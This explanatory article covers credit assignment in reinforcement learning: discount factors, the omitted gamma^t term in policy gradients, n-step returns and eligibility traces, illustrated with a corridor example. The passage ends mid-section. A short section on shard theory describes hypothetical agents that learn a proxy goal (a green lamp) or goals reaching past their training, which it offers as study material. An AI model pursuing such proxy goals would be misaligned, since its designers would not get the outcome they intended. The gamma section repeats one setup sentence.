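# How the timing of reward shapes what reinforcement learning strengthens: discounting, eligibility traces and distant goals

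## What reinforcement learning strengthens, and why timing matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score called the reward. After the program acts and receives a reward, a learning rule makes some of what it did more likely to happen again. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists applications including board games, car driving, circuit design and the navigation of stratospheric balloons. AI companies also use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models.

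In many of these tasks, the reward comes late and gives little information about which actions earned it. A chess game can run to forty moves a side and yield only one result, yet the learning rule must determine how much to strengthen each move. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, and Pignatelli and colleagues restate it as learning how much influence an action has on an outcome, from a finite amount of experience. Their survey collects half a dozen other wordings from the literature, which express similar ideas. The exact quantity that "credit" should stand for is less settled, and the survey offers no definitive answer.

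### A corridor of ten decisions

An agent starts at one end of a corridor with ten places in a row. At each place it can go on or leave by a side door. Leaving ends the run with no reward, while going on ten times brings the agent to the far end, where it receives a reward of 1. If an untrained agent, choosing at random, happens to reach the far end, which of its ten decisions should the learning rule strengthen, and by how much?

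Equal shares of credit seem fair in the corridor, because one wrong choice at any place would have lost the reward. But Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step, and the first choice alone decides whether it reaches the reward. Equal shares would then give most of the credit to decisions that changed nothing. Sharing credit by nearness to the reward would be even worse, because the one decision that mattered is the farthest away.

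Irrelevant behaviour can also get credit for the reward. Suppose the agent can hum as it walks, and happened to be humming at place 7. It is still rewarded, and from one successful run it cannot tell whether the humming or the walking led to the reward.

### From reward to update

Some definitions make the question precise. The agent is the program that makes the decisions. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s; for the untrained agent, the probability of going on is 1/2 at all ten places. An episode is one run of decisions whose rewards training uses together, so here a single trip down the corridor, complete or not. The reward r_t is the number that follows decision t. It is 1 after a decision to go on at place 10, and 0 everywhere else. The return of a decision is the sum of the rewards that follow it, up to the last decision T of the episode:

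$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The corridor figures here assume γ = 1, meaning no discounting, so each of the ten decisions on a complete trip has a return of 1.

The most direct way to turn returns into learning is the policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters θ (in a neural network, its weights), and after an episode the rule changes them as follows:

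$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t} C_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here α is a small step size and C_t is the credit for decision t. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of the chosen action fastest. The rule therefore raises the log-probability of each action the agent took in proportion to that action's credit, and lowers it where the credit is negative. The rule uses the logarithm because the gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π. Dividing by π makes the update larger for rare actions, which cancels the advantage that common actions would get from being chosen more often.

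Suppose each place in the corridor has its own number x, which starts at 0, and the probability of going on from that place is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With α = 0.1 and a credit of 1, a complete trip adds 0.05 to each x and raises each probability from 0.5 to about 0.5125.

When the credit is the return itself, this rule is right on average but very noisy. The humming at place 7 gets a credit of 1 along with everything else, and this error averages out only over many more trips, some with humming and some without. That is slow, because an untrained agent completes the corridor only about once in 1,024 tries.

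The usual remedy is a critic, a learned estimate V(s) of the return to expect from a given situation. Its target is the true expected return under the current policy, and a companion quantity gives the expected return once the agent has also picked a particular action:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\,(G_t \mid s_t = s), \qquad q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,(G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The difference between them is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation:

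$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

For the untrained agent at place 10, v is 1/2, because half the time it will go on and collect the reward. Going on has a q of 1, so its advantage is 1/2. The value halves with each place further back, from 1/4 at place 9 to 1/1,024 at place 1.

There are two common ways to put a critic to work. One subtracts V(s_t) from the return, which leaves the average update unchanged and removes much of the noise. The other does not wait for the return at all. It uses the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which compares the critic's estimate before a step with the reward received plus the discounted estimate after it:

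$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive TD error means that things went better over that one step than the critic's estimate implied. For a complete trip by the untrained agent, and a critic whose estimates happen to be exact, the two kinds of credit come out like this:

| Decision to go on at place | Critic's estimate beforehand | Return minus estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
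| 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns run in opposite directions, although both are sound estimates of the same advantage. The return minus the estimate counts everything that went better than expected from that decision to the end, including luck at later places, while the TD error covers only one step. The two agree when averaged over many episodes. Most runs that go on at place 1 fail later, and in those runs the return minus the estimate at place 1 is −0.001, which brings its average down to 0.001, the same as the TD error. Neither column alone shows which decision training strengthens most, because the agent faces place 1 in every episode but reaches place 10 in only one out of 512.

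All this assumes an exact critic, but early in training the critic is inaccurate. If it starts at 0 everywhere, the first complete trip produces a TD error of 1 at place 10 and 0 at the other nine places. A rule that uses the one-step TD error as credit then strengthens only the last decision. Eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent situations or actions, are one way to pass such an error back to earlier decisions.

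### Why the spread of credit might shape values

An update changes more than the agent's actions. In a neural network, the gradient runs back through every computation that helped make the chosen action probable, and the update adjusts those computations. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish dividing credit among a network's parameters, which they call structural credit assignment, from dividing it over time. But every update does both, so credit for a decision at place 3 acts on whatever was steering the agent there.

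Shard theory proposes that such adjustments build up into values. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner analyse human values as "shards", influences on decisions that past reinforcement built up and that are active in certain contexts. In the summary's example, a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. Udell and Noosphere89 extend the idea to artificial networks in a forum definition: when a shard's activity leads to reinforcement, its circuits grow stronger and it becomes more likely to activate again on similar inputs. On this account, reward shapes an agent's values, but the agent need not come to value reward itself. The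 person in the example comes to care about the friend, without any particular interest in the activity of a reward centre. If values grow out of whatever received credit, then a rule for spreading credit over time also indirectly affects which values can form.

In the friend example, the joke came seconds before the smile, but the decision to meet may have come hours before. Whether that decision is strengthened depends on how far back credit reaches. *Shard Theory*, an overview written within the SERI MATS research training programme, offers a guess that the brain has a crude built-in rule, which reinforces whatever computations were running in the last 30 seconds, minus those already running just before. In the corridor, with ten seconds per decision, that window covers places 8, 9 and 10. A steady aim of reaching the far end, active since place 1, would be subtracted, and the rule would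 strengthen only what was new near the end. The policy gradient with full returns has neither the window nor the subtraction.

The 30-second rule is an illustration, which the overview calls sloppy. It also says that shard theory has no good explanation for how people get better at assigning credit as they grow older, sometimes recognising a mistake long afterwards without a new punishment to prompt them. The overview estimates that the whole programme will probably not succeed.

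The writer gwern disputes the claim that reward need not become the goal, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. This dispute prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The matter is harder to settle for language models, because they have read about rewards and training before any reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Timing matters either way, because even an agent that cares about reward itself might care about the next reward or about all the reward it will ever get.

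### Three questions to keep apart

Much confusion about delayed reward comes from conflating what training maximises, how the learning rule estimates credit, and how far into the future the trained agent's own goals extend.

Training maximises the expected return. In the corridor, the expected return is the probability of getting through multiplied by the weight the discount factor gives to a reward ten decisions away. The designer sets this objective by choosing the rewards, the discount factor and when an episode ends.

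How credit is estimated is part of the training method and separate from the objective. Two engineers can train agents on the same corridor with the same objective, one using full returns and the other TD errors, and both can end up with an agent that always goes on. The agents may learn at very different speeds, and training may strengthen different decisions along the way. If a method gives early decisions little credit in the first thousand episodes, those decisions can still be important to the objective, because the low credit may only reflect a poor critic.

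How far ahead the agent's goals reach is a property of the trained network, and neither the objective nor the training method determines it by definition. An agent that has learned to walk the whole corridor every time may have an internal representation of the far end that steers it from place 1 onward, which would be a long-range intention. It may instead have ten separate habits and no representation of the end. Or, if a green lamp hangs at place 10, it may simply head for green lamps, because the lamp is close to the reward and present on every successful trip. The lamp would then be a proximal proxy, a nearby stand-in for the outcome the designer intended. All of these agents earn a reward of 1 per trip, so telling them apart would require changing the corridor, for example by hanging the lamp behind a side door.

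The discount factor γ is a setting in the training procedure, and the finished network need not contain it anywhere. Textbook writers commonly blur this distinction by calling an agent trained with γ near 0 myopic and one trained with γ near 1 farsighted, as if γ were a trait of the agent. The training horizon is the span of time over which consequences can affect the updates an agent receives, which in the corridor ends with the episode. The goal horizon is how far ahead the trained agent's goals lie. The agent that heads for green lamps has a goal horizon that ends just short of the reward. An agent that walked the ten places to reach something it wanted beyond the last door would have a goal horizon that extends past its training horizon.

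## The discount factor and how much later reward counts

The corridor figures so far used γ = 1, so the reward at the far end counted in full from every place. With a smaller γ, a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. At γ = 0.9, the reward of 1 at the end of the corridor is worth 0.9 from place 9 and only 0.39 from place 1.

A value of γ can be converted into an effective horizon or a half-life, both measured in steps. The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A reward of 1 at every step forever has the same value as an undiscounted reward of 1 at each step for that many steps. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight, and it equals ln 0.5 / ln γ.

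| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

More than a third of the total discount weight falls on rewards beyond the effective horizon. A large enough reward that late can still determine which action has the highest return.

### A choice that turns on γ

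Discounting makes success in the corridor worth less, but continuing at every place is still the best policy for any γ above 0, because the corridor has no other reward. Discounting can change the best policy when the agent has to choose between rewards. Suppose it chooses once between a reward of 1 after 3 steps and a reward of 5 after 30 steps.

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 after 3 steps and a reward of 5 after 30 steps. At γ = 0.9, the small reward is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 and the large one 5 × 0.9³⁰ = 0.21. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.97 and 3.70. The two are equal when γ²⁷ = 1/5, at about γ = 0.942. An agent that takes the small reward at γ = 0.9 has therefore learned correctly, because that reward is worth more under its objective. Better credit assignment would only make the agent take it more reliably.

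Raising γ limits the problem to longer delays but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 5 still counts for less than a reward of 1 that comes more than 160 steps sooner. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give a small example with rewards of 1 and 2, in which training at γ = 1/2 leads to the policy with the highest discounted return and the lowest undiscounted return. They add that any γ below 1 causes a similar problem if the task is long enough.

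### Why designers discount

Early reward is sometimes worth more than later reward. If money earns 1 per cent interest per step, a payment one step later is worth 1/1.01 as much, so γ is about 0.99. But Nota and Thomas think few real tasks work this way, and researchers usually judge agents by the undiscounted total reward even when they train with γ below 1.

A discount can also represent the risk that a run ends early. Suppose the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The chance that it lasts k more steps is γ^k, so the expected sum of undiscounted rewards equals the discounted return. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, mentions this equivalence as a way to turn a discounted problem into an undiscounted one by cutting each recorded run short at random, with probability 1 − γ per step. This throws away a lot of data. Under this interpretation, the effective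 horizon is the average length of a run, and discounting need not reflect a preference for earlier reward.

More often γ is used to make learning easier. A return over hundreds of steps accumulates randomness from every step, and discounting shrinks the later part of that noise. Discounting also speeds up the critic's learning. In the idealised case where the critic keeps a separate estimate for every situation and updates them all exactly, Pignatelli and colleagues note that each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, but may take 230 at γ = 0.99.

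In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) tested whether discounting helps in practice. They trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They scored the robots on undiscounted reward, so in theory the critic should use γ = 1. They tried five values from 0.95 to 1, and the best was always below 1.

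Lower noise explains part of this, but apparently not all of it. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra sampled steps to average over, which should steady its learning. The extra samples had roughly the expected effect at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. The critic seems to have predicted less accurately outside its training data at γ = 1. Another variant replaced discounting with a plain sum of the next H rewards, which changes how far ahead the critic predicts without scaling down the noise. An intermediate H usually worked best, but when the network had to learn every horizon up to 1,024 steps anyway, the longest was nearly always among the best choices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting distant reward requires different internal features, which can be harder to learn, though they do not claim that the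 difficulty always rises with γ.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) similarly propose treating a lower γ as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. With little data, estimates of distant reward may mostly fit noise in the sample. Designers can lower γ for such reasons without preferring early reward. A designer may want the reward of 5 after 30 steps but set γ to 0.9 because training is more stable at that value, and so end up with an objective that favours the earlier reward of 1. When episodes are short enough, designers can skip discounting, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that γ = 1 is common for language models.

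### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, continue indefinitely rather than in episodes, so their undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity. The standard argument for discounting is that it keeps the sum finite. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is the wrong way to solve this problem.

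Their argument starts from the usual definition of the best policy in such a task, which is a policy whose discounted return is at least as high as every other policy's in every situation. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each situation. Large problems require function approximation, where a network with limited capacity replaces those stored choices, and the network may be unable to represent that policy. Among the policies it can represent, one typically does better in some situations and another in others. The definition provides no way to rank them, so there is nothing definite to maximise.

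The obvious repair is to average the discounted values over situations, but then someone must choose the weights. Weighting by where the agent starts gives a definite objective, but it puts great emphasis on situations the agent may never see again. Naik and colleagues consider weighting by how often the agent visits each situation, and here something odd happens:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s)$$

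Here d_π(s) is the long-run share of time the policy spends in situation s, v with the superscript γ is the discounted value of that situation, and r_π(s) is the expected reward on the next step. The right-hand side is the average reward per step, which does not contain γ. If the agent already visits situations in their long-run proportions, it expects the same reward on every future step, so any fixed weighting of those steps ranks policies the same way. Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward directly.

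An agent might repeatedly choose between a reward of 1 after 3 steps and a reward of 5 after 30 steps. If the choice returns as soon as the agent collects its reward, always taking the small reward earns 1/3 per step and always taking the large one earns 1/6, so the small one is better. If the choice returns only once every 30 steps, the small reward earns 1/30 per step and the large one 5/30, so the large one is better. The average-reward objective favors the better option in both cases with no horizon to set, whereas an agent with γ = 0.9 would take the small reward in both.

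In a finite problem, there is a critical value of γ above which the best discounted policy also maximises average reward. Naik and colleagues argue against relying on a high γ because this critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer does not know beforehand, and because most methods for learning discounted values become unstable as γ nears 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats these arguments and also cites shrinking action gaps, the differences in value between the best action and the next best. With steady rewards, values grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), while a choice with only passing effects changes them by a fixed amount, so the critic must detect a small difference between very large numbers.

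The title of the Naik paper slightly overstates its argument. An objective weighted by starting situations is well defined, and the objection is that it suits never-ending tasks badly. The argument also doesn't apply to games, corridors or any other task with real episodes, where the sum of rewards from the start ranks all policies. Naik and colleagues accept that discounting might still be useful inside an algorithm whose goal is average reward.

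### Hyperbolic discounting

A constant factor per step gives exponential discounting. Psychologists often fit a different curve to the choices of people and animals, the hyperbolic one, in which a reward after a delay of D steps has the weight

$$w(D) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa D}$$

with κ setting how steep the curve is. At κ = 1, the first step of delay halves the weight, while the step from 30 to 31 removes only about 3 per cent of what is left. Exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 removes 10 per cent each time.

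This difference can make an agent change its mind. Take the same two rewards and compare them at the moment of choice and again ten steps earlier:

| When the agent compares them | Exponential, γ = 0.9: near reward | Exponential: far reward | Hyperbolic, κ = 1: near reward | Hyperbolic: far reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the choice | 0.254 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| At the choice | 0.729 | 0.212 | 0.250 | 0.161 |

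Under exponential discounting, the near reward is worth 3.4 times the far one at both moments, because waiting multiplies both values by the same factor. The hyperbolic agent plans to take the 5 but switches to the 1 when the near reward is a little under six steps away. Judged by its earlier preference, it would do better if it could commit to the 5 in advance.

Averaging exponential discounting over an unknown γ can produce hyperbolic discounting. If γ is again the chance of surviving each step, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average of γ^D is 1/(1 + D), which is the hyperbola with κ = 1. An agent that has survived ten steps has evidence that the risk is low, and it keeps to its plan if it revises its discounting accordingly. Its preferences reverse only if it applies the original curve afresh at every moment.

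Reinforcement learning mostly uses exponential discounting, under which the return follows a simple recursion, G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}. The TD error depends on this recursion. Hyperbolic discounting has no such recursion, and Naik and colleagues point out that its weights sum to infinity, which restricts it to tasks that end.

### The factor that most implementations leave out

When the method is exact and the only reward comes at the end, a γ below 1 does not make training strengthen late decisions more than early ones, even though late decisions are closer to the reward.

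Number the decisions from 0, so that place 1 of the corridor is t = 0. The discounted objective is the expected return as seen from the start of the episode:

$$J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right)$$

Decision t can affect only r_t and what comes after. Seen from the start, those rewards add up to γ^t r_t + γ^(t+1) r_(t+1) + …, which is γ^t G_t. The exact gradient is therefore

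$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)$$

Discounting enters twice. Inside G_t it covers the wait from the decision to the reward, and the outer γ^t covers the wait from the start to the decision. If the only reward is R, after decision T, then G_t = γ^(T−t) R, and the total weight is

$$\gamma^t \cdot \gamma^{T-t} R = \gamma^T R$$

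Because t cancels, every decision in the episode gets the same factor. A smaller γ shrinks all the updates without giving later decisions more relative weight.

The tilt appears when the outer factor is missing. The simple update rule in the introduction, with the return as credit, has no such factor; this made no difference there because γ was 1. For one complete trip down the corridor at γ = 0.9, the weights are:

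| Decision to go on at place | With γ^t | Without γ^t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 1.000 |

The values in the middle column remain equal when failed trips are included in the average. In the undiscounted corridor, the untrained agent's advantage for going on is 512 times larger at place 10 than at place 1, but the agent reaches place 10 only once in 512 trips, so the average is the same at both places. Discounting with the outer factor kept multiplies both averages by 0.387.

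This imbalance grows with episode length. At γ = 0.99, without the outer factor, the first decision of a thousand-step episode gets about 1/23,000 of the weight of the last.

Leaving out γ^t is normal practice. Thomas found the omission in several popular algorithms whose developers had claimed their estimates were unbiased. Nota and Thomas checked all eight policy-gradient algorithms in the Stable Baselines library, including PPO, and found that none explicitly weights its updates by γ^t. Only one of the eight papers mentions the omission, and two make false claims about which gradient their update follows.

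Nota and Thomas also prove that the update without γ^t need not be the gradient of any objective. Their counterexample is in effect a corridor with two places, where the probabilities of going on are p₁ and p₂. Each probability has its own parameter, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the derivatives. The exact gradient's components are γp₁′p₂ and γp₁p₂′. Without the outer factor, the second component becomes p₁p₂′. In a true gradient, the effect of the first parameter on the second component must equal the effect of the second parameter on the first component. Here the first effect is p₁′p₂′ and the second is γp₁′p₂′, because the update gives the later step extra weight, so no objective fits. An October 2026 revision of the paper clarifies that the theorem covers the plain update summed over episodes from the current policy, and does not settle what complete algorithms such as PPO do.

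In a corridor where each place has its own parameter, dropping the outer factor does little damage. Every component of the update still favours going on, so the agent learns the right policy, though it learns its late decisions before its early ones. Shared parameters are more dangerous. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, one parameter sets the probability of the same action everywhere. At the first step, that action earns 1 and the alternative earns −1. At the second step, it earns −2 and the alternative earns 2, but it then leads to a reward of 100 instead of −100. With γ = 0, the exact gradient depends only on the first step and favours the action. Without the outer factor, the loss at the second step outweighs the gain at the first, and the final 100 is not counted. Training therefore drives the agent to the worst policy by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure. The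 example is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar ones exist at γ = 0.99 for long tasks.

Whether leaving out γ^t favours late decisions also depends on how the task pays out. A reward that comes at once and depends on a single decision gives different weights from a reward at the end:

| Update | Single reward at the end | Separate reward right after each decision |
|---|---|---|
| With γ^t | γ^T for every decision | γ^t, so early decisions weigh more |
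| Without γ^t | γ^(T−t), so late decisions weigh more | 1 for every decision |

Thomas tested a case close to the one in the right-hand column. His agent moved along a line from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and lost more reward the further its action was from its position, but it had to use roughly the same action throughout. Without discounting, the best compromise is 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the first few positions account for nearly all of the discounted total, so the best action is close to 0. Algorithms that included the γ^t factor found this lower value, while those without it stayed near the undiscounted answer of 0.5.

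So the usual update may make more sense as a rough method for the undiscounted objective. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that the update's error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If training raises γ towards 1 fast enough while the step size shrinks, the usual guarantees of gradient ascent apply again. The constant can be large, and the bound used in the proof grows with the length of the episode. For a single late reward, the tilt is part of this error, because the undiscounted objective would also weight all the decisions equally.

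Putting γ^t back makes the update exact for the discounted objective, but late experience then counts for very little. At γ = 0.99, decision 500 would get a weight of 0.007 even if its reward followed at once. Thomas recommended his own corrected algorithms only where maximising discounted reward is absolutely critical. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with and without γ^t on twelve combinations of simulated robot and discount factor, scoring by discounted return, which should favour the exact version. The usual version, which omits γ^t, scored higher in eight. When they let late experience train only the network's shared internal features, and not the policy directly, the exact version improved in all eight and roughly matched the usual one in five. Most of the benefit of omitting γ^t thus seems to come from what the network learns about its surroundings from late data.

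They then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, once γ^t had fallen below 0.05. Learning from late experience now worked against the score, and the usual version lost by a wide margin in ten of the twelve. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the late data but corrects for how often each situation would count under the discounted objective.

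## How n-step returns and eligibility traces carry credit to earlier decisions

When the critic starts at 0 everywhere, one-step TD errors credit only the last decision of the first complete trip down the corridor, even without discounting. This is because the critic adjusts its estimate for each place towards the reward from one step plus its estimate for the next place, and at places 1 to 9 both are still 0.

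Full returns carry credit to all ten places at once, but they also credit humming at place 7 with the agent's later luck at places 8, 9 and 10. A one-step target excludes that luck because it uses the critic's single estimate for place 8, which is the same whether or not the agent hummed. Methods between these extremes let the designer accept more noise in exchange for carrying credit further back at once.

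### Looking n steps ahead

An n-step return adds up the next n rewards and uses the critic's estimate for everything after them:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

If the episode ends within n steps, the n-step return equals the full return because there is nothing left to estimate. The learning rule moves V(s_t) towards the n-step return by a fraction α of the gap between them.

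A larger n makes the target depend less on the critic. If updates were exact, each round would multiply the critic's largest error by at most γ^n instead of γ. At γ = 0.99, cutting that error to a tenth would then take at most 23 rounds of ten-step updates, compared with at most 230 rounds of one-step updates. But real training uses sampled episodes, and a sampled ten-step return contains the randomness of ten steps.

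The gap between an n-step return and the critic's estimate is also a sum of TD errors. For n = 2:

$$\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + \gamma\big(r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big) = G_t^{(2)} - V(s_t)$$

The estimate for the middle situation, V(s_{t+1}), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same thing happens at every intermediate step for larger n, which gives

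$$G_t^{(n)} - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l}$$

This holds as long as the critic's estimates don't change during the episode.

### Averaging over every n

In an n-step return, a reward on the nth step enters the target directly, but a reward one step later enters only if the critic already predicts it. Averaging returns of different lengths is one way to make this cutoff less abrupt. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* give the example of a target made of half a two-step return and half a four-step return, and add that any positive weights summing to 1 will work.

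The λ-return uses weights that shrink by a constant factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step. For an episode whose last decision is T:

$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{T-t} G_t$$

At λ = 0.8, the one-step return gets a weight of 0.2, the two-step return 0.16 and the three-step return 0.128. The full return gets whatever weight remains when the episode ends. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the one-step return, and setting it to 1 leaves only the full return.

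In terms of TD errors the λ-return is simpler than its definition suggests. The error δ_{t+l} appears, multiplied by γ^l, in every n-step return that is longer than l steps. The weights of those returns add up to (1 − λ)(λ^l + λ^(l+1) + …), which is λ^l. The gap between the λ-return and the old estimate is therefore

$$G_t^\lambda - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

so each TD error counts for less by a factor of γλ for every step that separates it from the decision.

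*Eligibility Traces* compares these targets on a random walk along a line of 19 places. The test measured how far the critic's estimates were from the true values over the first ten episodes, for many combinations of step size with n or λ. Intermediate values of n gave smaller errors than either extreme, as did intermediate values of λ. The best λ-return was slightly more accurate than the best n-step return. The task is tiny and the critic has a separate estimate for each place, so the result illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show which setting is best in larger problems.

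### The eligibility trace

The agent cannot compute the λ-return at place 1 while it is still at place 1, because the formula needs everything that happens later. Another set of lecture slides, *Eligibility Trace + TD(λ) & Start of Model-based*, calls this way of calculating "acausal". The eligibility trace gets round the difficulty by remembering the past. Each situation s has a trace e(s), which starts the episode at 0 and changes at every step:

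$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

All traces fade by the factor γλ, and the trace of the present situation then rises by 1. Once the agent has acted and the TD error is available, the rule changes every estimate in proportion to its trace:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\, \delta_t\, e_t(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

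This algorithm is TD(λ). It needs only the current TD error and one extra number per situation, so it can run during an episode and also works on tasks that never end. If the critic is a neural network or another function with shared parameters, the algorithm keeps one trace per parameter and, at each step, adds the gradient of V(s_t) with respect to that parameter.

A situation that comes up repeatedly builds a larger trace. The slides *Eligibility Traces I* describe this as a mixture of two rules of thumb, crediting what happened most often and crediting what happened most recently. Their example is a shock that could have been caused by a bell or a light. Suppose the bell rang three times, once per step, and the light then flashed once just before the shock. With γλ = 0.8, the bell's trace at the shock is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95, against 1 for the light, so the bell gets more of the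 credit. With γλ = 0.5, the bell's trace is only 0.875 and the light gets more. A trace depends only on when and how often things happened, so the rule needs further experience to separate causes from coincidences.

### Why both calculations give the same total

If TD(λ) saves its changes and applies them only when the episode ends, it changes each estimate by exactly as much as updating towards the λ-return would. Mansour (2000) proves this in a few lines in *Equality of schemes using backward and forward updates*, by writing the trace as a sum over past visits and then adding the same terms in a different order.

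Let the indicator 1(s_k = s) be 1 if the agent was in situation s at step k, and 0 otherwise. Each visit adds 1 to the trace, and that 1 has faded by (γλ)^(t−k) when step t comes. The total change that the trace makes to V(s) is therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s) = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T} \delta_t \sum_{k=0}^{t} (\gamma\lambda)^{t-k}\, \mathbf{1}(s_k = s)$$

This sum runs over all pairs of a visit k and a TD error t at the same step or later. Grouping the pairs by visit instead of by TD error gives

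$$\alpha \sum_{k=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}(s_k = s) \sum_{t=k}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t-k}\, \delta_t = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}(s_k = s)\,\big(G_k^\lambda - V(s_k)\big)$$

The last step uses the formula that expresses the λ-return in terms of TD errors, which gives the total change from updating towards the λ-return at every visit.

The last three places of the corridor illustrate the regrouping. When the untrained agent makes a complete trip, with an exact critic, γ = 1 and λ = 0.8, the TD errors at places 8, 9 and 10 are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

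| Estimate that changes | From the error at place 8 | From the error at place 9 | From the error at place 10 | Total change, divided by α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 8 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.645 |
| Place 9 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| Place 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The trace fills in this table column by column as each TD error occurs, whereas the λ-return fills it in row by row after the trip. For place 8, the λ-return is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.77. Subtracting the old estimate of 0.125 gives 0.645, the total of the first row.

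When the rule applies its changes during the episode, the match is generally only approximate, because earlier TD errors have altered the estimates used to compute later ones. DTU Compute's *Lecture 12 handout* (2025) works through the simpler case of a situation that the agent visits just once. The corridor fits this case throughout because the agent never returns to a place. No estimate changes until after its last use in the trip, so immediate updates give the same result as delayed ones.

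### The corridor after its first success

With all estimates at 0 and γ = 1, the first complete trip has one TD error that isn't 0, the error of 1 at place 10. The methods differ only in how far back they carry it:

| Place | One-step return | Three-step return | Trace with λ = 0.8 | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
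| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries are changes in the critic's estimates, in multiples of α. The entry for place 1 in the trace column is 0.8⁹ because the trace fades by a factor of 0.8 on each of the nine steps from place 1 to place 10. The λ-return gives the same figure because, at place 1, every return shorter than ten steps is 0 and the full return of 1 has a weight of 0.8⁹.

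One-step learning has not lost the reward for good. On the next trip to get as far as place 9, the critic's estimate for place 10 is above 0, so going on at place 9 produces a positive TD error. To see how fast value moves back, suppose the agent's next trips are all complete and α is 1/2. The estimates after one-step learning are then:

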